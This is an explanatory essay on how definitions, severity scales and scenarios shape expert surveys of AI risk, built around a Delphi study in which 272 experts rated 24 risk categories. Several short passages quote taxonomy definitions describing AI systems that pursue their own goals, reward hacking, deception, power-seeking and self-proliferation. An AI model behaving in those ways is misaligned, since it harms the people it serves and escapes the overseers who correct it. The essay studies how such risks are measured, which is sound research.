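# Standardized Definitions and Framing in Expert Ratings of AI Risks

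## Why surveys define AI risks before experts rate them

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from people who know a subject well. Analysts use it when there are too few past events to calculate a frequency. Engineers have used it to estimate the chance of rare reactor failures, and ecologists to estimate the decline of species that are hard to count. Researchers now ask specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) similar questions. Some harms from AI, such as fraud with cloned voices, already happen and produce data, but others, such as an AI-assisted weapon that kills a million people, have no precedent, so any estimate of their risk has to rely on judgement.

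A Delphi study is one form of expert elicitation. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to sway the rest, and answering again lets experts revise their views after reading an argument they had not considered.

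Before experts can rate AI risks individually, someone has to divide the risks into categories. A risk taxonomy is a list of these categories, each with a name and a description. Many survey designers give every respondent the same description, which makes it a standardized definition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts and 24 AI risks.

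### Where the 24 definitions came from

Saeri and colleagues took their definitions from the AI Risk Repository, a public database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) built it because writers on AI risk often use the same word for different things. For example, published taxonomies put different harms under "privacy". Of the 65 documents in the March 2025 version of the database, only eight explicitly defined "risk", and their definitions differed. One defined risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, another multiplied hazard by exposure and vulnerability, and most combined the probability of a harm with its severity.

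The group began with a literature search that returned 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these, using a machine-learning tool to prioritize which to read next, and found 43 documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They later added 22 more from recommendations. The group extracted 1,612 risks from the 65 documents, keeping the original wording as far as possible.

They sorted these risks using best-fit framework synthesis, in which a researcher tries to fit material into an existing classification and revises the classification where the material does not fit. They started with a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which listed six areas of risk from language models, the programs behind chatbots. One author sorted 100 risks into it and found no place for technical failures or security holes in AI systems, so the group added a seventh area. After another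 100 risks, they broadened labels that fitted only chatbots and added a category for the welfare of AI systems themselves. The author then sorted the remaining 577 risks, and the group split the category for AI systems that pursue their own goals because it had mixed up how a system behaves with what it can do.

Those steps produced 23 categories. A 24th, for risks that arise when many AI systems interact, appears in the final table. The taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Each domain contains two to six subdomains, and Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate these 24 subdomains.

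The definitions are short, and a single word can include or exclude a whole class of events. Subdomain 3.1, "false or misleading information", covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". This includes a chatbot that invents a drug dose, but a government's use of the same chatbot to flood social media with invented reports belongs to subdomain 4.1, which covers the use of AI for "large-scale disinformation campaigns". Weidinger and colleagues drew this boundary before the Repository did, confining misinformation to output without malicious intent on the user's part. But the name of subdomain 3.1 doesn't indicate the boundary, and an expert who saw only the name could reasonably think of election propaganda.

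The term "large-scale" in subdomain 4.1 also excludes cases where one person lies to a small audience. Some of these cases fit subdomain 4.3, which covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, but someone who spreads a false rumour about a neighbour for fun is harder to place.

### What a survey can define

Besides the risk itself, a survey designer can fix three things in advance: the harm scale, the scenario and the response format. Saeri and colleagues used a severity scale from negligible to catastrophic and described each level in terms of deaths, financial losses and other kinds of damage. The scenario is what experts should assume about the rest of the world, such as whether governments and companies take new precautions. The response format is how experts give their ratings. They might pick one level of harm, name a single probability or, as in this Delphi study, divide 100 percentage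 points among the levels.

Any of the four can change a rating while the other three stay the same. An expert who thinks a disaster with ten thousand deaths is fairly likely may think one with a million deaths is very unlikely, so their rating of a "catastrophic" risk depends on how many deaths they take the word to mean. The same expert may give a low probability if they assume regulators will act and a high one if they assume regulators won't. So a survey can define its risks carefully and still leave respondents to guess what scale of harm to consider and what to assume about regulators.

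A change of wording can change experts' answers for two reasons. A scope change is a change in answers that is justified because the new wording asks about something different. If a designer deletes "inadvertently" from subdomain 3.1, the subdomain also covers deliberate propaganda, and an expert is right to raise the estimate. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the phrasing of a question when its subject stays the same. A 10% chance that a catastrophe happens and a 90% chance that it does not are the same forecast, so an expert who finds one acceptable and the other alarming has reacted to the phrasing.

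The distinction is hard to apply in practice. The definition of subdomain 4.2, on cyberattacks and weapons, gives lethal autonomous weapons and chemical and biological weapons as examples. Removing the examples would not change the formal scope, but ratings might still fall, for at least two reasons. Experts might forget some kinds of weapon without the reminder, which is a framing effect close to what psychologists call unpacking. Or some experts might not take "weapon development" to include nerve agents unless the examples correct that misreading. A researcher could not tell which had happened from the ratings alone, and would also need to know what respondents took the words to mean.

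### Why designers fix the wording

Surveys standardize definitions mainly so that every expert rates the same risk. Suppose one expert rates "false information" with invented legal citations in mind and answers 5%, while another thinks of election propaganda and answers 30%. They have not disagreed, because they rated different risks. Their ratings are not comparable, so even identical answers would not have shown that they agreed.

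Slattery and colleagues hope that a common taxonomy will reduce what they call "illusory disagreements", but they expect real disputes about how to classify and rank risks to continue. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that the Delphi method lets experts who differ because they misunderstood a definition correct themselves in a later round, after seeing what others wrote. On this view, definitions remove some verbal disagreement before experts first answer, and repeated rounds remove some of the rest.

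The concern with wording is older than surveys about AI. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separated epistemic uncertainty, which is about determinate facts, from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from language. Collecting more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it won't show a surveyor what a respondent meant by "large".

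Linguistic uncertainty has several sources, and Burgman (2014), in *Risk, assumptions and uncertainty*, gives one-line definitions of four. All of them turn up easily in talk about AI:

- Ambiguity arises when a word has two or more meanings and it is unclear which one the speaker intends. "Bias" means a systematic error to a statistician and unfair treatment to most other people.
- Vagueness means that a term has borderline cases. "Mass harm" plainly covers a million deaths and plainly does not cover one, but nobody can point to the number where it starts.
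- Underspecificity is unwanted generality. "AI will harm some workers" leaves open which workers, and how badly.
- Context dependence is a problem when the speaker fails to specify the context. A "severe" financial loss for a family is a rounding error for a bank.

A written definition can usually settle an ambiguity by choosing one of the meanings. Vagueness is harder to remove, because the ordinary words in a definition have borderline cases of their own. For example, suppose a company knows that its chatbot makes mistakes and sells it anyway. Two careful experts could read the definition of subdomain 3.1 several times and still disagree about whether the chatbot spreads false information "inadvertently".

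Decision analysts have a stricter standard, the clarity test, which goes back to the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard. It involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but makes no judgements. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will misinformation from AI be a serious problem by 2030?" fails. "Will more than one million people die by September 2030 because of false information that AI systems inadvertently generated?" comes much closer to passing, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask how to count a death with several causes, and could not settle the case of the company with the faulty chatbot.

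The Repository's definitions only partly pass this test. Slattery and colleagues wrote them so that people could sort published risks into categories, which is easier than assigning a probability to an event. They list prioritizing risks with expert ratings as one use of the taxonomy, but they also write that it gives no criteria for deciding when a system poses a given risk. A survey designer who borrows the definitions has to add the missing parts, and the severity scale, the scenario and the deadline supply some of them.

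Another approach is to let the experts find problems in the wording. Burgman and others developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for elicitation in fields such as conservation and biosecurity. Experts make private estimates, take part in a facilitated discussion, and then make second private estimates, which the analysts combine. One purpose of the discussion is to check whether the experts have been answering the same question. Analysts still need a clear definition, but the protocol is designed with the expectation that the first draft will have gaps.

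Surveys also need clear boundaries between risks to avoid double counting. If experts include deliberate propaganda in both subdomain 3.1 and subdomain 4.1, the ranking will count the same harm twice. The word "inadvertently" prevents this if the experts notice it, but it is unclear how well the taxonomy as a whole does so. Saeri and colleagues write that its designers intended the categories to be mutually exclusive, and that this mattered for the Delphi study because experts had to rate distinct risks. Yet Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are "not mutually exclusive", and give AI-generated disinformation as an example of overlap. They put each published risk into the single category that fitted it best. This prevents duplicate entries in a database, but experts may still consider the same harm when rating different categories.

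Some overlaps come from mixing causes with harms. Subdomain 6.4, "competitive dynamics", covers developers or states racing each other, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Any resulting damage would come through those systems, which other subdomains also cover. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not separate instrumental risks, such as a badly trained system, from terminal ones, such as the harm that system causes. This may not matter much for ranking concerns, but it is a bigger problem for adding up the 24 probabilities.

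Finally, fixed wording allows other researchers to repeat the survey. If a second team asks the same question in 2028 and gets a higher number, the shared text rules out the possibility that they asked about something else. This only works if later surveys keep the old text. But the Repository is updated over time, and it had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by the time Saeri and colleagues published their results. A future survey with a single set of questions would struggle to use improved definitions and still be comparable with the 2025 results.

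### Do AI experts share a vocabulary?

Surveys would not need to define AI risks if specialists already understood the terms in the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence on whether they do. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and reported on 111 respondents. They rated their familiarity with several terms on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

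A third of Field's respondents had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than people, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but the body of the paper gives it as the share who knew the term well or fairly well.) Specialised terms from mainstream machine learning were not familiar to everyone either. The share was 41% for Markov random fields, a standard statistical model.

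Given these numbers, it is risky to assume that experts will understand a term the survey doesn't define. Field measured only how familiar people said they were with each term, so the results can't be used to tell whether experts who know a term agree on its meaning. Two researchers could both "know well" what alignment is and still define it differently. The sample is also small, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

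In the same survey, most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to the same idea in ordinary words. A plain description lets people express a view on something even if they don't know its technical name.

The description has to be plain, though. The Repository's definition of subdomain 7.1, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, mentions "reward hacking" and "goal misgeneralisation" without explaining either one. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the measure of success, and goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. A standardized definition that uses such terms without explaining them gives all respondents the same wording, but some will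 understand little of it. This was probably less of a problem in the Delphi study than it would have been among Field's respondents, because the panelists rated severity only for risks within their declared expertise.

### What a definition does to the numbers

A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, shows how differences in reading feed into differences in ratings. Variance measures spread: it is the average squared distance from the mean. Let "reading" stand for the way an expert understands the name of a risk. Then

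Var(rating) = E[Var(rating | reading)] + Var(E[rating | reading])

Here E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among experts who share a given reading". The first term on the right is the average spread among experts who understand the risk in the same way, which reflects disagreement about the world and any carelessness or noise. The second term is the spread between the average ratings from groups with different readings. It arises because experts have rated different things, and designers hope to remove it.

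In an invented example, half of a panel reads "false information" broadly, so that it includes propaganda, and gives a catastrophe a mean probability of 20%. The other half reads it narrowly, as accidents only, and gives a mean of 10%. The variance within each half is 25, in squared percentage points. The mean of the whole panel is 15%, and each half's mean is 5 points away from it, so the second term, the variance between the halves, is 5 squared, or 25. Adding the variance within the halves gives a total of 50.

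Now suppose the designers add a narrow definition, and every expert follows it and rates only accidents. The second term drops to zero, so the variance falls from 50 to 25, and the mean moves from 15% to 10%. A definition can therefore improve agreement and also determine the answer.

| Invented case | Mean | Variance within readings | Variance between readings | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
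| No definition, half read broadly | 15% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Narrow definition, all follow it | 10% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Broad definition, all follow it | 20% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Narrow definition, one in ten still reads broadly | 11% | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The last row shows the effect of inattention. If a share *p* of the panel reads the risk broadly and the mean ratings for the two readings differ by *d* points, the variance between readings is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². With *p* at 0.1 and *d* at 10, it is 9. So if a tenth of the panel skims past "inadvertently", more than a third of the verbal disagreement that the definition was supposed to remove can remain.

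The example also assumes that the two halves differ only in how they read the words, which is often doubtful. People who read a risk broadly may also be more worried about AI in general. Field found a similar link between familiarity and outlook. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Suppose that 4 of the 10 points between the two halves reflect such a difference in outlook and 6 reflect the wording. Under the narrow definition, the half that read the risk broadly would come down to 14%, not 10%. The panel's mean would be 12% and its variance 29. An analyst who attributed the whole gap to wording would have overestimated the definition's effect.

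Variance may also fall because a definition's one vivid example leads the whole panel to picture that example and ignore the rest of the category. The result would look like consensus even though the experts had considered less of the risk than before, so a drop in variance is weak evidence that a definition is good. In the table, the narrow and broad definitions produce the same agreement, but the broad one produces twice the estimated probability of catastrophe.

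## A 2025 survey that showed 272 experts the same 24 definitions

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study online from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026. Before experts rated a risk, the survey showed them its definition from the AI Risk Repository. The experts then estimated how severe the harm would be, using a scale and two scenarios that also had fixed wording. Everyone who rated a given risk saw the same text, but the experts didn't all rate the same risks, which limits comparisons between risks even where the wording is clear.

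### Recruitment and the three rounds

Experts needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for example at an AI research laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank) or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 experts, 228 met both requirements. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% were from North America or Europe. About 45% worked at universities, and nine worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

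The researchers wrote to people in their own database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They invited 826 people in these two ways, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or responded to outreach through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried about them than other specialists are.

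In September the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw how the group had answered, along with other experts' anonymized reasons, and could change their ratings. In November they did the same with the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

To save time, the survey pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so experts who were content with a rating could keep it without rereading the definition. By the final round, the feedback on severity included panelists' comments on each risk and an AI-generated summary of them. An expert's idea of a risk could therefore come partly from what other panelists had written.

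### Dividing 100 points among five levels of harm

MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the severity question. For each risk, experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. They divided 100 points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who expected steady, moderate damage might put 80 points on "substantial" and 20 on "severe", while someone who expected either nothing or a disaster might put 70 on "negligible" and 30 on "catastrophic". Neither could have expressed their uncertainty by choosing a single level.

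The definition came before the question, which contained only the name of the risk, so an expert could answer without reading the definition.

Experts answered twice for each risk, once under each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

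The severity scale was a grid with five rows, one for each level, and ten columns for different kinds of harm. Five columns covered injuries and deaths, financial losses, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. The other five covered harmful content, unequal treatment, loss of privacy, and violations of human rights and of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues adapted it from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and from work by Simon Mylius. Four of the columns, slightly shortened, look like this:

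| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to moderately offensive content | None to minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech or harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
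| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalization, nationwide disinformation | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global breakdown of truth and trust | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

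Experts were instructed to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. In the privacy column, a breach affecting more than a million people is severe. A leak of two million people's records therefore counts as severe even if nobody loses money or gets hurt, the same level as an accident that kills half a million people.

This instruction matters most at the top of the scale. A risk counts as catastrophic if the harm reaches the bottom row in any of the ten columns, so the probability of catastrophe must be at least that of the most likely column. Suppose an expert thinks a risk has a 2% chance of killing more than a million people and a 20% chance of costing more than $100 billion. Under the instructions, the expert should answer between 20% and 22%, depending on how often the two would happen together. A reader who takes that answer as the chance of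 a million deaths would overestimate that chance at least tenfold.

The columns also don't match each other well. The severe level starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which works out at $1 million per death. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues did not intend these thresholds as a price on human life, and they warn that the levels may not be equivalent across columns. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. But the thresholds still affect the ratings, because a risk that mainly costs money can reach "catastrophic" more easily than one that mainly kills people.

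Some cells combine words and numbers that imply different levels of severity. The catastrophic cell for financial loss pairs the phrase "economic collapse" with a range that starts at $100 billion. That is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output and, spread over many countries, would not look like a collapse to most people. An expert who relies on the phrase would give a much lower probability than one who relies on the number. The scale also omits losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot but not the severe level.

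The question's published wording also doesn't specify whether experts should add up many small losses from separate incidents over the five-year period. If AI-enabled fraud cost $25 billion a year, the five-year total would be $125 billion, which counts as catastrophic. An expert who considered only the largest single fraud would choose a much lower level.

Finally, the scale sometimes counts the risk itself as harm. The definition of subdomain 4.1 covers "large-scale disinformation campaigns", and the scale's column on toxic or malicious content gives nationwide disinformation as an example of severe harm. The column on democratic norms lists widespread misinformation campaigns as only minor harm. Under the rule about the highest level, an expert could rate such a campaign as severe simply because it happened, without considering whether it changed anyone's vote.

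### What the panels estimated

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, a single number from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with an example. If a risk has a 20% probability of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic, its expected severity is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

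The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (6.4) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (4.2) | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
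| Power centralization (6.1) | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information (3.1) | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Only 0.05 points separate the top risk from the fifth, so the order within the top five means little. Mean severity also treats the five levels as equally far apart, although the step from severe to catastrophic covers far more deaths than the step from minor to substantial. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, the same as a risk with equal chances of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. This helps explain how false information could come fifth in mean severity despite having a much lower probability of catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks. Its panel must have assigned more probability to the middle levels.

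The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the experts who answered, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and records how much the mean changes. They show how far the estimate might move with a different selection of similar experts. They don't account for errors that the whole panel shares, so an interval would be just as narrow if every expert on weapons misread the definition in the same way.

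Of the 24 risks, 18 had a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a different sample of experts could have put that risk below 10%. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it.

The 21.5% figure is the average number of points experts gave to the Catastrophic level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity Rankings*, an online chart of the results, describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but experts did not choose a level. The average also doesn't show how much experts agreed. A mean of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone gave 20 points, or one in which a fifth gave 100 points and the rest gave none. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability catastrophe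 deserves, and they did not apply their test for consensus to the severity ratings.

The other mistake is to combine the 18 figures into one overall chance of catastrophe. The researchers warned against this in MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact. If 18 risks each have a probability of 10% and all describe the same catastrophe, the chance that it happens is 10%. If the risks are instead independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The survey didn't ask how the risks relate, so its results are consistent with either figure.

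### Why the mitigation scenario was brief

Mean severity fell for every risk under pragmatic mitigations, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for AI systems that pursue their own goals (subdomain 7.1), which ended at 9%. No risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

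Saeri and colleagues deliberately described this scenario in only one sentence. They considered a more specific version, such as spending a fixed percentage of gross domestic product (GDP) on mitigation, but expected experts to anchor on the number without knowing what it would buy. A detailed list of policies would also have committed the panel to assumptions that some experts might reasonably reject. With no description at all, some experts would have imagined the best possible response and others the worst.

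The drawback is that experts may have rated different policies. "Pragmatic" could mean voluntary safety tests to one expert and a licensing law with heavy fines to another. Saeri and colleagues say that this adds noise to the comparison between scenarios. Noise tends to average out in a large panel, but some of the differences could be systematic. Security specialists might think of restrictions on who can use a model, which a company can introduce in weeks, while environmental specialists might think of cleaner power stations, which take years to build. The size of the fall for each risk would then partly depend on what people in that field regard as pragmatic.

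Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for the larger falls among the most serious risks. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or a high estimate may have further to fall. The last explanation probably isn't enough on its own. The estimated probability of catastrophe fell by about 58% for competitive dynamics, 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralization. If the falls depended only on the starting estimates, these percentages should be more similar, though chance could explain some of the spread with panels of this size.

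For some risks, the scenario also changes the risk itself. The definition of subdomain 6.5, "governance failure", covers inadequate regulation that doesn't keep pace with AI. The business-as-usual scenario, in which governments add no new measures, comes close to assuming that this failure has already happened, while the pragmatic mitigations scenario comes close to assuming that it hasn't. For fraud or cyberattacks, the two scenarios change how well society defends itself but not the threat itself. So ratings that fall equally in two subdomains could mean quite different things.

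Comparing the two scenarios for a single risk still has one advantage over comparing two risks. The same experts gave both ratings, so any general tendency to give high or low numbers affects both. But the experts also knew that one scenario was supposed to be better, so it is not surprising that all 24 estimates fell.

### Cues in the definitions

Some of the 24 definitions describe an outcome and others a cause, and a few already indicate how bad the harm could be.

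Only two of the definitions contain the phrase "mass harm". It appears in both the name and the description of subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", and twice in the description of subdomain 7.2, on dangerous capabilities. These two risks have the highest probabilities of catastrophe in the top five. The definition of false information instead mentions "physical, emotional, or material harms" to people who act on false beliefs, which suggests individual victims. An expert about to divide 100 points might well think of larger disasters after reading "mass harm".

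The phrase "mass harm" may also have had no effect on the ratings. Weapons can kill large numbers of people however they are defined, and the Repository's definitions presumably include the phrase because the source documents described these risks that way. Competitive dynamics, whose definition lacks the phrase, received the same mean severity rating, 3.49. The study can't separate the effect of the phrase from experts' opinion of the danger, because every expert who rated weapons or dangerous capabilities saw a definition that included it.

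The definition of competitive dynamics describes a cause, the race between developers or states. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. To rate its severity, an expert has to decide how much of the later damage to attribute to the race. If a rushed product helps someone build a weapon, one expert might count all the deaths under competitive dynamics and another only under weapons.

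Subdomain 7.4, "lack of transparency or interpretability", raises a similar problem. Its definition lists mistrust, trouble enforcing rules and an inability to find and correct errors. None of these directly kills anyone, but an error in a medical system could if nobody can find it. Experts will rate the risk low if they count only the listed consequences, but may rate it high if they also count the deaths that could follow.

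The definition of subdomain 7.5, on AI welfare, covers "ethical considerations" about how people treat AI systems that might be sentient, including discussions about their rights. It doesn't describe a harmful event. An expert can judge how likely it is that AI systems will suffer, or that people will make bad decisions because they wrongly believe the systems are suffering, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for an ethical consideration to cause severe harm by 2030. The researchers left this risk out of their main figures.

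Definitions can also be very broad. The one for dangerous capabilities lists eight abilities, including deception, weapons development, cyber-offense and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading copies of itself). It includes harm caused by malicious people, misaligned AI systems or system failures. As written, it covers much of subdomain 4.2 (people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks) and much of subdomain 7.1 (AI systems pursuing their own goals).

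This overlap allows a rough check on how experts read the category. Under business as usual, the estimates for subdomains 4.2 and 7.1 were 21.0% and about 17%. If dangerous capabilities (subdomain 7.2) fully included both, its probability would range from 21.0%, if every catastrophe from misaligned AI also counted as a weapons catastrophe, to about 38%, if the two kinds never coincided. The actual estimate was 21.5%, close to the minimum, so experts may have read the definition more narrowly than its text suggests. The check is only rough because an attack with simple autonomous drones might fit subdomain 4.2 but not 7.2, and because different people rated the three risks.

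In the paper, Saeri and colleagues explain that harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also result from misalignment or accident. This rule is useful, but the definitions don't include it.

### More than one version of the wording

The study's published materials contain several versions of the definitions, although a standardized definition should have only one. Supplementary File 1 lists all 24 definitions in a table, and Supplementary File 14 repeats them to introduce quotations from experts. Most of the differences in wording are small, but some change the meaning.

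The clearest case is subdomain 7.1. According to File 1, misaligned behaviour "may result in" an AI system using dangerous capabilities, such as manipulation and deception, to seek power. File 14 reverses cause and effect, so that misaligned behaviour "may result from" the system using those capabilities. An expert who read the File 1 version could imagine a faulty goal leading to deception and then to a loss of control. The File 14 version makes the dangerous capability a source of the problem, which blurs the boundary with subdomain 7.2. Both versions mention seeking power, so the difference might not have changed the ratings much.

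The files also differ on toxic content, where only File 14 mentions AI "creating" or "describing" harmful material. For weapons, File 1 spells out "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and high-yield explosives", while File 14 uses the abbreviation CBRNE, which a specialist in another field may not recognize.

MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, on the project's website, gives a third version. Its short definition of subdomain 4.2 ends with "or otherwise cause mass harm", whereas both supplementary files refer to using weapons to cause mass harm. Taken literally, the website's version covers any way of using AI to hurt large numbers of people, so a difference in ratings between the two versions would reflect their difference in scope. MIT Sloan describes subdomain 3.1 as the creation and spread of "sophisticated false information". The definition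 covers only information that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, whereas "sophisticated" suggests a skilled propagandist.

There is some evidence that the experts saw the File 1 wording. The paper's main results table uses it, and Saeri and colleagues write in a note to the table that they presented the full names and descriptions to experts. But the table covers only the top five risks, and subdomain 7.1 isn't one of them. The survey file on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public archive for research materials, would settle the question, and anyone who wants to repeat the study should check it before copying a definition from the paper.

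### Different panels for different risks

Experts rated severity only for subdomains in which they said they had expertise. The panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 71 for false information, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 120 for dangerous capabilities. The 272 experts declared expertise 2,296 times across the 24 subdomains, or about 8.4 times each, so the panels overlapped, but no two were identical.

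Saeri and colleagues chose this design because a specialist in data centres may know little about nerve agents. The drawback is that a difference between two risks may come from the people who rated them. Let M_A(a) be the mean rating of risk A by panel a, and M_B(b) the mean rating of risk B by panel b. The difference between them has two parts:

M_A(a) − M_B(b) = [M_A(a) − M_B(a)] + [M_B(a) − M_B(b)]

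The first bracket is the difference between panel a's ratings of risks A and B. The second is the difference between the two panels' ratings of risk B. In a hypothetical example, panel a gives risk A a 20% probability of catastrophe and would give risk B 15%, but panel b gives risk B 10%. The published gap would be 10 points, and half of it would come from the choice of panel.

Standardized definitions can't remove this second part, because people who read a definition the same way may still differ in how much they worry. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially concerned about their own fields. If this concern were equally strong in every field, it would raise all 24 estimates and leave the ranking roughly intact. It could distort the ranking if, say, specialists in AI misalignment tend to be alarmed by it, while specialists in unequal performance across groups tend to see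 their subject as a manageable technical problem. Since the data are public, a researcher could compare two risks using only the experts who rated both, though the sample would be smaller.

In one part of the survey, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

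This list differs from the severity ranking. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI came 8th among top concerns but 20th by severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not among the top five concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks that stand out to people outside the field, or that they cared about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The second explanation could apply to overreliance, since its definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which none of the scale's ten columns covers.

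The contrast between false information and disinformation is harder to interpret. Accidental false information ranked in the top five by severity but not among the top five concerns, while the reverse was true of deliberate disinformation. Experts who saw all the risks together may have noticed that propaganda had its own category, while some of those who rated false information separately may have included propaganda in it. But the top-concerns question changed the panel, the task and the response format together, so the results can't show which change caused the difference.

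No group in the study rated the risks from their names alone, so there is no estimate of how much wider the spread of ratings would have been without definitions, or of whether the means would have been higher or lower. Comparing the September and November ratings wouldn't provide one, because the experts had access to the definitions from the start. Any change between rounds could come from the feedback, from second thoughts or from the 58 people who did not complete all three rounds.

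## How experts interpreted the definitions, in their own comments

The Delphi study had no group without definitions, but Saeri and colleagues invited experts to explain their ratings in writing. Some explanations show which meaning the expert had in mind. In several cases two experts read the same text differently, and a few experts objected to the wording.

### How the researchers chose the comments

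The study's supplement contains about 120 excerpts, four or five for each risk. They come from comments in the October and November rounds and from an open question about the three risks that concerned each expert most. Saeri and colleagues looked for excerpts that reflected a pattern across several experts, gave reasoning no other excerpt gave, named something specific such as a mechanism or a sector, and were clear and grammatical.

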